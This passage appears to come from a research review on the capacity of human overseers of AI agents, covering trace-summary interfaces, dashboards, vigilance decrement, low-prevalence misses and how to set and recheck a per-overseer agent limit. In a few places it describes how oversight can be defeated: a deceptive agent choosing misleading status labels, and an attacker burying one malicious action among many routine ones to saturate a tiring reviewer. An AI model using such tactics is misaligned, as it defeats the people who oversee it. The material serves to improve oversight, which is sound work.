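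In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and agent together produced wrong results for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

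The faulty pizza order shows why reading the log may not be enough. The log recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser cart contained only two. Participants also found the trace long and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point.

The second study tested three ways to condense a finished trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation design gave a short written account with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to a museum. Eight participants had already taken part in the first study.

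| Design | Right about faulty answers | Right about correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants often accepted a faulty answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. That may explain why the flowchart, which emphasised the process most, had the worst result. However, each design was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The times also include the time participants spent thinking aloud and typing answers. Participants preferred the specification on average, but the eight who also judged which display best supported checking ranked the original full trace first.

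The third study, a much fairer test, compared the original trace with a new interface that linked a specification to highlighted passages and screenshots. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants used both interfaces in a balanced order and judged four answers on each, two correct and two faulty. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

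Overall accuracy was 73% with the original trace and 77% with the new interface. Readers can work out the underlying counts from the published percentages and average ratings.

| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken to reject a faulty answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
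| Confidence when accepting a faulty answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught the same number of faulty answers with both interfaces, so the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. They found errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, a medium-sized effect (Hedges' g = −0.65, or about two thirds of a standard deviation). However, the 95% interval (−1.54 to 0.12) includes no effect.

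The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, participants were clearly less confident when they accepted a faulty answer than when they accepted a correct one. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the prominent green ticks contributed. They had written the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met it. Participants missed only 11 errors with each interface, so the size of the rise in confidence is very uncertain, and its interval starts at about zero.

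Measuring a threshold would have shown whether the saved time lets people check longer runs. The experimenter could fix the time limit at five minutes and use a staircase to vary the length of the run, to find the longest one that people can judge with 79% accuracy on each interface. This method might also reveal an advantage that the fixed tasks were too few to detect. With 48 judgements per interface, the difference in accuracy has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, so a gain of 15 points could have gone unnoticed.

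### A dashboard for parallel coding sessions

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot for following work in progress rather than finished traces. It combines a planning screen that shows which tasks depend on one another, a logger that summarises each session, and a dashboard that flags agents that have finished, failed, stalled or asked a question. Sixteen developers, most fairly new to running agents in parallel, each worked on one small software project with the tool and another without it. Each project had six tickets (small programming tasks) and a 20-minute limit. The experiment balanced whether developers used the tool first or second, and on which project.

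| Measure | Usual tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

Developers had 63% higher throughput with ParallelPilot than with their usual tools and used about one more agent at peak, both significant differences. The real gain in throughput may have been larger, because 14 of the 16 developers ran out of tickets when using ParallelPilot. The rise in perceived control was not significant (p = 0.41), and neither was the change in how well developers felt their interventions had redirected the agents. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference,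 four chose ParallelPilot and three chose their usual tools.

The ratings suggest that the dashboard helped people notice events more than it helped them understand the work. Ratings for noticing when an agent needed attention rose more than twice as much as ratings for knowing what each agent was doing, and the second increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two developers said that in their usual setup, checking each session refreshed their memory of what its agent was doing. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation." A display that makes agents easier to track may therefore also remove some of the checking that helps people remember what each one is doing.

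The peak number of agents measures how many agents people chose to run, not the most they could follow. The same limit applies to the ratio between the two peaks, 1.41 (3.25 divided by 2.31). The planning screen may have encouraged people to split the work further. The study also tested the whole package, so the gains could come mostly from better planning instead of better monitoring. The developers in the study did not have to review code, and the researchers only checked briefly that the changes behind each completed ticket existed.

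To measure what the dashboard adds, an experimenter could replay the same recorded sessions in ordinary terminals and on the dashboard, without the planning screen. After each replay, the overseer would say what a randomly chosen agent was doing and whether it had broken an instruction. For each question, a separate staircase procedure would adjust the number of sessions based on the overseer's answers, to estimate the threshold beyond which the overseer could no longer answer reliably. If the dashboard raised the threshold for the first question by 40% but left the second unchanged, it would let people run more agents without helping them catch more faults.

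### Watching an agent use websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to live monitoring. They built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they may not want. The patterns included a pre-ticked consent box and a false claim that visitors had to register. Twenty-two people each completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's agent Operator doing the other eight. Operator's "watch mode" lets a user follow the agent and intervene, but in the experiment everyone who watched a given task saw the same recording, with the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another.

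On 10 of the 16 websites, people avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped on 14, but their results table doesn't support that. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33% avoided when working alone and 80% when overseeing. For false registration requirements, avoidance fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people.

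The agent's own caution probably explains some of the gain. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The overseers also often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, which protected them even when they hadn't recognised the manipulation. They reported being unaware of a dark pattern slightly more often when overseeing than when working alone (66% against 59%).

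Overseers tended to look only at what the agent was doing, a narrowing of attention known as attentional tunnelling. One said of the products the agent had not clicked on, "I did not even see other ones." The two-panel layout made this worse. Eight people described switching back and forth between the panels, often missing actions because the screen changed too fast. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made its choices. Tang and colleagues recommend showing the reasons and actions together on the web page, with highlights and a compact timeline.

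Because the recordings were fixed, this design could easily become a threshold experiment. The experimenter would remove the pause button and use a staircase procedure to vary the playback speed, once with the two panels and once with the combined display. That would show how fast an agent can work before people start to miss its actions, and how much that limit depends on the layout. Questions about options the agent passed over would measure attentional tunnelling, which questions about its actions alone would not detect.

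### Change blindness and lists of changes

People often miss large changes on a screen, especially if they look away briefly or attend to something else. Psychologists call this change blindness. It is a serious problem for status cards and other displays that show only the current situation.

Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* describes two experiments on a simplified naval display. Undergraduates watched aircraft moving around a ship and reported important changes in their course, speed or electronic emissions. From time to time, they had to turn away for a minute to do mental arithmetic. In the first experiment, they correctly identified only 34% of critical changes with a display similar to the navy's own. They had expected to do better, since their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried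 the task.

To help people notice changes on a map of aircraft, Smallman and St. John added a running list of those changes. Software detected each significant change and added a row with the time, the aircraft and what had changed. Selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map, and users could sort the list by aircraft or type of change. When the map was crowded with 40 aircraft, people identified changes 80% faster using this list than using the ordinary display. A list that wasn't linked to the map helped less. Adding red circles around the changed aircraft brought no further improvement. The circles cluttered the map and all looked the same.

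The second experiment tested whether people could catch up after an interruption by replaying what they had missed at 20 times normal speed.

| Display | Changes detected |
|---|---|
| Current situation only | 60% |
| Fast replay | 60% |
| Fast replay with changes marked | Nearly 80% |
| Linked list of changes | 100% |

Replay alone did not help, perhaps because changes are just as hard to notice the second time. Someone returning to a coding agent would probably do better with a list of changes, such as "altered the users table", than with a fast replay of the terminal. But the naval list's inventors evaluated it themselves, and their participants only had to report changes and sometimes do arithmetic. The software's task was also easier, because it can detect a change in an aircraft's course from a few numbers, whereas deciding which of an agent's file edits matter requires judgement.

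*Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), an independent test, found that the same kind of list can hurt performance. In the first experiment, 51 students played a tactical coordinator on a frigate, and 25 of them had the list. All of them had to notice changes while also classifying aircraft by threat and scheduling missiles. The students with the list missed more changes and felt more overloaded than those without it. In a second experiment, where noticing changes was the only task, the list helped.

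Vallières and colleagues distinguish between changes that people never look at and changes they look at without noticing. A list gives people another chance to see a change they never looked at, but it also adds something to read, which may leave less attention for what they do look at. Eye-tracking data from the second experiment in *Supporting dynamic change detection* fit this account. In the 15 seconds after a change they went on to detect, people looked at the aircraft on the radar for 1.6 seconds when they didn't have the list and about 1 second when they did. When people with the list missed a change, they had still spent an average of 2.7 seconds on that aircraft using the list, though this varied widely between people.

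Overseers of coding agents are more like the busy tactical coordinators than people who only watch for changes, since they also answer questions, review code and start new tasks. Experiments that test a list of changes should therefore give overseers some of this other work. Otherwise, the list may raise the threshold in the laboratory even though it would lower it on the job.

### Emojis, coloured words and swarms

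A proposal on an AI safety forum goes further and suggests replacing most of the text with pictures. Its argument is that overseers who have seconds or minutes to act can't rely on reading, because people process text too slowly. Vision can take in more at once, process many things in parallel and pick out anomalies quickly. The proposed displays include the following:

- **Emoji labels.** The agent marks each step with a symbol for what it is doing, such as searching, feeling unsure or going back.
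- **Coloured words.** A probe, a small program that estimates a property such as deception from a model's internal activity, colours each token as it appears. Hue and saturation could show two probes at once.
- **Images of internal states.** Software converts the model's internal activity into a picture, so that a dog appears when the model is processing the idea of a dog. A stream of pictures would form a video, and one video could combine hundreds of agents.
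- **Swarm displays.** Each agent is a moving particle whose colour shows its state, with links between agents that interact.

According to the proposal, people may not be needed for such fast monitoring, because weaker AI systems that developers trust can probably do anything a person can do in a few minutes. People would then monitor only decisions that are rare and important enough to justify human attention, and areas where the weaker systems are unreliable.

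This concession seriously weakens the case for coloured words. If a probe is accurate, a program can raise an alarm whenever the probe's reading passes a set level, and nobody has to watch the colours. If it is inaccurate, some of the colours the overseer sees will be wrong. Codex writes about 34 tokens a second, so a probe that wrongly turned 1% of them red would produce about 20 red tokens a minute for each agent. People would add most if they could recognise patterns across several signals that nobody had thought to program an alarm for.

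A display that condenses an agent's activity can also hide what the agent is doing wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task may label every step with the right emoji and still produce the wrong result, and a deceptive agent could choose misleading labels. The green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface had a similar weakness because they repeated the agent's own account. Probes and images of internal states don't depend on what the agent reports, but the software may misinterpret the internal activity.

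Showing agents as a swarm of moving particles could work well for finding one that has stopped, since people can quickly spot one red particle among a hundred grey ones. Following particular agents through the swarm would be much harder, because people can track only a few identical moving objects at once. Keeping each agent in a fixed place would avoid that problem.

No published study seems to have tested whether any of these displays helps people oversee agents, though someone has built a chat window that colours a model's words according to a deception probe. Emoji labels would be the easiest to test. The experimenter could replay the same runs as a plain text log, a log with emojis, and emojis alone, with one label in ten deliberately wrong. One staircase procedure would measure how many actions a minute overseers can follow, and another how many they can watch while still catching seeded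 deviations. The labels would probably raise the first threshold, but could lower the second if overseers stopped reading the text.

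## Turning a threshold into a working limit

The working limit is the load a team assigns to an overseer in practice, and it has to be lower than the measured threshold. If the threshold is eight agents, an overseer watching eight still gets one question in five wrong. The threshold also comes from trials that last about half a minute, in which the overseer knows a question is coming. On a real shift, the overseer watches for hours, and a serious fault may turn up only once a week.

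### From 79% accuracy to 95%

In this constructed example, an overseer's accuracy falls to 79.4%, the target of the three-correct staircase, at eight agents. The curve is logistic with a spread of 1.5 agents, and there are no lucky guesses or lapses. If the team requires 95% accuracy, the load has to fall to

$$8 - 1.5\left(\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} - \ln\frac{0.794}{0.206}\right) = 8 - 1.5\,(2.94 - 1.35) \approx 5.6 \text{ agents}$$

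The limit is therefore five agents, where the curve gives an accuracy of about 97%. With six it would be 94%. Even with five, the overseer is right about all of them at once only 84% of the time if errors about different agents are independent.

The limit depends on the spread as much as on the threshold. If the spread were 3 agents instead of 1.5, the same threshold would give a limit of three. A staircase doesn't measure the spread well, so the team should check the result with trials at four, five and six agents. The threshold is also uncertain, and if its standard error is 0.6 agents, about the same as in Clark and colleagues' tracking test, a cautious team would subtract about one more agent before rounding down, which gives a limit of four.

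Guessing makes the limit too high. On a question with three equally likely answers, someone who knows the answer 92.5% of the time and guesses the rest of the time will score 95%. If the eight-agent threshold came from such a question, and the team wants overseers to know the answer 95% of the time, the load falls to 4.8 agents, which rounds down to a limit of four.

Lapses have a larger effect. The table keeps the threshold at eight agents and the spread at 1.5, with no guessing.

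| Lapse rate | Load at 95% accuracy | Limit in whole agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.6 | 5 |
| 1% | 5.3 | 5 |
| 2% | 4.99 | 4 |
| 4% | 3.5 | 3 |
| 5% or more | None | None |

An overseer with a lapse rate of 5% gets closer to 95% accuracy as the load shrinks but never reaches it, even with one agent. If the target is 95%, the team can't meet it by assigning this person fewer agents. It has to reduce the lapses, for example with breaks or a better alarm button, or accept a lower target.

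### What happens over a long watch

During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth observed that radar operators detected fewer signals the longer they kept watch. He studied this with a clock test, in which a pointer moves in regular steps and occasionally makes a double jump that the watcher has to report. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes a modern version with one step every two seconds and 32 double jumps in about 33 minutes, so roughly one step in 31 is a double jump. Mackworth's own tests lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people made mistakes.

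This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of research on it. In Mackworth's studies, the decrement was clear after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of responses.

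Researchers still disagree about whether people's sensitivity (d′) falls during a watch or they start to demand stronger evidence before responding. In the 1970s, Raja Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly, at about 24 a minute, and people have to compare each one with something in memory. At the average pace in Zhu and colleagues' coding logs, about nine agents would produce that many tool calls.

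A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell more widely, in most of the 138 conditions it covered. The average fall was 0.71 times the random variation in scores. Only eight conditions combined symbols with comparisons from memory, as an overseer does when checking text against remembered instructions. In those eight, the average fall was 0.78 at low event rates and 0.76 at high ones. Eight conditions are very few, but they give no reason to think that a slow stream of agent actions protects overseers from this decline.

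Some of this apparent loss of sensitivity may come from people who stop looking. The overseer described earlier caught 80% of seeded deviations and flagged 10% of sound actions, for a d′ of 2.12. If this person ignores the screen for a quarter of the second hour and performs as before for the rest, the rates fall to 60% and 7.5%. The calculated d′ drops to 1.69, and $c$ rises from 0.22 to 0.59. The overseer appears less sensitive and more reluctant to raise an alarm, but both changes come entirely from the time spent not watching.

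Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that many common vigilance tasks can't reliably separate these causes, often because people raise so few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate describe one remedy, which is to ask people how sure they are. This gives more information than a yes or no.

By a rough calculation, a long watch could lower the limit from five agents to four. Klein and Feltmate quote John Swets's finding from the 1970s that when d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. An unbiased overseer who judges equal numbers of faulty and sound actions with 95% accuracy has a d′ of about 3.3. A 20% fall would reduce d′ to 2.6 and accuracy to 91%. To finish the watch at 95%, the overseer would have to start at about 98%. If judging faults follows the same curve as the tracking example, the overseer could start at that accuracy with 4.2 agents, which rounds down to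 four.

Changing the display may help the overseer more than removing an agent. In 1971, Donald Broadbent concluded that detection doesn't decline over a watch when the signal stays visible. An action printed to a terminal can scroll off in seconds, but a list can keep it visible until the overseer dismisses it.

### Rare faults

People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare, even in short sessions. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that lowering the share of trials with a target can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists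 and airport security officers are susceptible to this effect too.

Much of this research uses still images that people can study for as long as they like, so keeping actions on the screen won't solve the problem. The effect also occurs with moving displays, according to *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (Hedges' g = −1.80), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which may be a sign of publication bias. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked the necessary data.

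A constructed example shows how many more faults an overseer can miss just by becoming less willing to flag actions. Suppose that when half the actions are faulty, an overseer catches 90% of the faults and flags 10% of the sound actions. When faults become rare, the overseer can still tell faulty actions from sound ones equally well, but catches only 65% of the faults and flags about 1.5% of the sound actions. At 8 actions a minute, that means about 7 needless interruptions an hour instead of 48, so the overseer's caution is understandable. But the overseer now misses about a third of the faults, and a threshold experiment with frequent faults would not have revealed this.

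Mind wandering may be part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since someone who isn't looking raises fewer alarms of every kind and so appears more reluctant to raise them.

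The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to reduce it, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

Feedback can reduce the vigilance decrement but worsen the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback after every trial. Nearly all of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. It therefore makes sense to give feedback during short practice bursts with many faults, but not to confirm every uneventful minute of a real watch.

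### A confirmation watch

The calculations so far give a proposed limit, which a long watch can test. For a limit of five agents, the test could work as follows.

1. Replay recorded runs from five agents for as long as a real watch, such as two hours, without pauses.
2. Place six seeded deviations in the stream, two in each 40-minute period, at irregular times.
3. Tell overseers that faults may occur, but not how many or when, and give no feedback until the end.
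4. Record every alarm, including false ones, and how sure the overseer was.
5. Give a similar group the same watch with only three agents.

At 2.6 actions a minute each, the five agents produce 1,560 actions in two hours, so about 0.4% of them are faulty. That is close to the prevalence of cancer in breast screening, which *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts at three or four cases per 1,000 women. As in the threshold trials, the deviations should be ones that most people recognise when they have time to look.

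The lighter watch shows whether overseers miss faults because they have too many agents to follow. If they miss a third of the faults whether they follow three agents or five, a lower limit on agents won't help, and the team should try shorter watches or a display that keeps actions visible.

Six faults are too few to estimate one person's detection rate well, so the team has to combine results across overseers. If ten overseers catch 54 of their 60 faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%. For the team to be 95% confident that the rate exceeds 95%, the overseers would have to catch all 60. If they missed one, the team would need at least 93 faults in total. Small declines are also hard to detect. With 20 faults in each 40-minute period, the team could be fairly sure of a decline from 19 caught to 13, but not of a smaller one.

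### The red line of mental workload

Aviation researchers have looked for a similar limit, called the red line, in people's ratings of their own workload. One common measure, the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, turns ratings of time pressure, mental effort and stress into a score from 0 to 100. In 1988, Reid and Colle placed the red line at 40, give or take 10, based mainly on laboratory tasks. A later estimate from an air-to-ground combat task, which used an objective standard of performance, fell within the same range.

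Predicting when someone will cross the red line is harder. In one project, neural networks used data from eight people doing combinations of tracking and tone-counting tasks. The networks were right 85% to 95% of the time on their training data, but only 70% to 75% of the time on new data.

A red line describes the overseer's state, such as a workload score of 40. A team can't assign that state directly, but it can assign what is on the screen, such as five agents, which is what a load threshold describes. Workload ratings are poor evidence that someone has lost track, but they can show how much capacity an overseer has in reserve. Mansikka (2016) argues that pilots should perform acceptably while keeping enough mental capacity for unexpected demands. Two overseers may both be 96% accurate with five agents, one easily and the other only just. The second will probably do worse when an agent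 deletes the wrong directory and the overseer has to respond.

Ratings are worth collecting every half hour or so during the confirmation watch. If accuracy holds up but most overseers' ratings are well above 50 by the end, the limit leaves little margin for a bad day. The missile experiment's threshold of about 70% busy is a similar red line, based on time instead of feelings.

### Deciding which cases to send to a person

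A team can also base a limit on how serious different mistakes are, instead of choosing a target such as 95%. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, did this for people who check individual cases. Participants followed a decision tree to label objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and did six rounds at each load in random order. They could rest between rounds, so the results leave out most of the effect of fatigue.

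A person who followed the tree perfectly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others. Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model predicted the participants' average rates to within 10 percentage points. In the model, a person takes 12 seconds per object, which allows ten in two minutes, and the computer labels the rest at random.

| Objects in two minutes | Hostile objects caught | False alarms |
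|---|---|---|
| 6 or 9 | 87% | 5% |
| 12 | 81% | 12% |
| 15 | 75% | 20% |

The rates for an ordinary group are probably worse. Kaza and colleagues excluded 10 of the 28 participants for completing fewer than 55% of the tasks, and people like these are the ones a working limit most needs to protect.

The referral rule combines these rates with the software's own estimate of how likely each object is to be hostile. If that probability is $p$, a missed hostile object costs 12 and a false alarm costs 8, then the expected saving from referring the object to a person with $w$ objects to classify is

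$$R(p,w) = \min\{8(1-p),\,12p\} - \left[8(1-p)F(w) + 12p\,(1-H(w))\right]$$

The first term is the loss if the software decides, and the second is the loss if the person does. $H(w)$ and $F(w)$ are the person's hit and false-alarm rates at load $w$. For each possible load, the software picks the objects with the largest reductions in loss and adds those reductions up. It then chooses the load with the highest total.

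Using the rates from the simple model, the expected costs for two objects are as follows.

| Chance that the object is hostile | Software decides | Person with 9 objects decides | Person with 15 objects decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.8 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.7 |

Referring the doubtful object is worthwhile whether the person has nine objects or 15. Referring the fairly clear one helps slightly with nine objects but does harm with 15, and it also takes time away from the others.

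In a second experiment, with usable data from 14 participants, Kaza and colleagues compared this rule with one that referred seven of every 30 objects at random. The better rule usually referred no more than nine, just below the ten that the simple model allows. It led to significantly lower costs (t = 25.6 with 13 degrees of freedom), but random referral is a weak comparison. Participants also seem to have worked on the same 12 batches of objects, so the result is stronger evidence that the rule would work for other people than that it would work on other batches.

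The experiment is about approving cases rather than watching a live stream, but a team that oversees agents could use the same method. The team would measure hit and false-alarm rates at several loads, estimate the harm from each kind of error, and find the load at which sending the overseer one more action does more harm than good.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds fatigue to this kind of calculation. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a set level, which means that a person has to approve them. The simulated person is perfectly reliable for the first $C$ reviews and then gets worse with each one. After $\ell$ reviews, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

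$$r(\ell) = \max\{0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\max(0,\,\ell - C)\}$$

With a capacity of 25, reliability starts to fall after the 25th review and reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan ran the simulation on 125 difficult agent actions that he had chosen and labelled himself.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to the reviewer |
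|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer was less safe than sending about two thirds, because harmless actions took attention away from dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many routine ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions when the guard escalated 88% of them, but a guard that escalated 26% prevented the attack until there were about 100 routine actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, also identifies a failure to guard against, in which oversight saturates too fast for people to intervene.

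These numbers all come from a simulated reviewer. Turan states that he assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and that the best share falls below 100% because of that assumption. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, even after a break, whereas Mackworth found that half an hour's rest could restore performance. The percentages are therefore no guide to how much a team should escalate. The useful question is how reliability changes with the number of reviews, and a team could answer it by plotting the results of its confirmation watches in the same way.

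### Estimating load from a submarine's own data

Many overseers have other work that comes and goes, so a fixed limit won't match their capacity all day. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes adjusting the load automatically on submarines. Its example is a fire control technician, who helps track nearby vessels and plan weapon use. The technician would also review an AI system's reasoning about security alerts from a network of nearly a thousand devices.

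The system would estimate how busy the technician is from data that the submarine already records, without sensors on the body. Load would count as high if the submarine was tracking more than 15 contacts, had made three or more manoeuvres in an hour, had a torpedo tube open or was operating at periscope depth. As load rose, software would handle more of the routine alerts and show the technician only the riskiest step of a trace. It would log everything it handled and still send the technician occasional cases to review, so that they didn't get used to trusting it.

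The proposal treats the danger of a cyberattack separately from the technician's workload. When outside connections are open, the system would show more alerts, however busy the technician is. This matters because the work is demanding when a submarine is near the surface in crowded waters, which is also a bad time to miss an intrusion.

Nobody has tested the idea. Conklin and colleagues describe their main claim, that such data can predict how well people review, as a hypothesis, and their rules as candidates that need calibration. The role of alert volume also needs settling, because they use it to estimate load in their description of the system but warn in their list of rules that an attacker could influence it.

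A software team could try a simpler version with two limits, such as five agents on a normal day and three while the overseer handles an outage or reviews a colleague's code. The team would choose the second limit by measuring thresholds again while overseers do that other work.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Even a well-tested limit may not last. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires, because people lose practice at the work, think less critically and trust the system too readily. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983. As automation does more, operators have fewer chances to keep up their skills, but they still have to take over in the rare situations that need those skills most.

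The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on the loss of skills under automation, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, and developers' accounts of how dull and tiring it is to supervise coding agents. None of this work measures how well the same people catch agents' faults before and after months of overseeing them. Brain connectivity during essay writing is also a poor guide to whether someone would notice a forbidden database change. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no measurements of its own, and some of its evidence about developers comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Passi co-wrote both papers.

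Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This shows that adapting may be difficult, but not that overseers get worse. Practice with an interface clearly can improve thresholds, at least at first. Overseers may well get better at saying what each agent is doing while getting worse at recognising a mistake, and a team that repeats only the tracking question would miss that decline.

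The paper's remedies are worth trying even if the claim turns out to be too strong, because most also address fatigue. They include enforced breaks, shifts for long or high-stakes tasks, rotating people between overseeing tasks and doing them, and regular work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Such signs may be useful, but Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their coding experiment that neither activity nor confidence alone shows whether someone is really overseeing an agent.

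Planted errors are a more direct check. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding known errors to agents' normal output and responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is a poor trigger for these responses, because an overseer who catches 95% of errors and sees two planted ones each working day will still miss about one every two weeks.

A better rule might be to act when an overseer misses at least four of 20 planted faults. That would wrongly flag an overseer with a 95% detection rate about 2% of the time, and correctly flag one whose rate had fallen to 70% about 89% of the time. At two planted faults a day, each check takes two working weeks. The faults must be harmless even if nobody stops them.

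There is less reason to expect planted errors alone to improve detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that adding known cases to a screener's workload was no more sensitive than having a second person screen the same images. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors can also become a form of surveillance. If managers use the results to rank overseers, the overseers have a reason to flag everything, so the team also has to count false alarms.

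### How often to measure again

No study shows how fast an overseer's threshold changes over months, so the first schedule has to be a guess based on how much room the limit leaves. In the example at the start of this section, accuracy falls to 95% at 5.6 agents and the limit is five, which leaves 0.6 agents to spare. If that load fell by 0.2 agents a month, the margin would last

$$\frac{5.6 - 5}{0.2} \approx 3 \text{ months}$$

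Three months is a reasonable starting interval between tests, and it is long enough for a change in a group's average threshold to show up. If each threshold has a standard error of 0.6 agents, an average fall of about 0.4 agents among 20 overseers would be hard to explain by chance, but one person's threshold would have to fall by about 1.7 agents to be equally convincing. The quarterly test should therefore be used to decide whether to change the limit for the whole team, with planted errors, breaks and retraining used for individuals.

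After two or three rounds, the team can replace the guess with the rate of change it has measured. If the average has hardly moved, testing twice a year may be enough. Each round should include tracking questions and seeded deviations, on recordings that the overseers haven't seen. The team could also run a short confirmation watch once a year to check whether long shifts are becoming harder to sustain.

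A new interface, a new kind of work or a cluster of missed planted errors makes the old threshold doubtful and calls for a new measurement straight away. Faster agents can also make a limit out of date if it is set as a number of agents. Five agents that work twice as fast produce as many actions as ten did before, which is more than the original threshold of eight agents. If the team has also recorded its limit in actions per minute, it can reduce the number of agents immediately and measure again afterwards.
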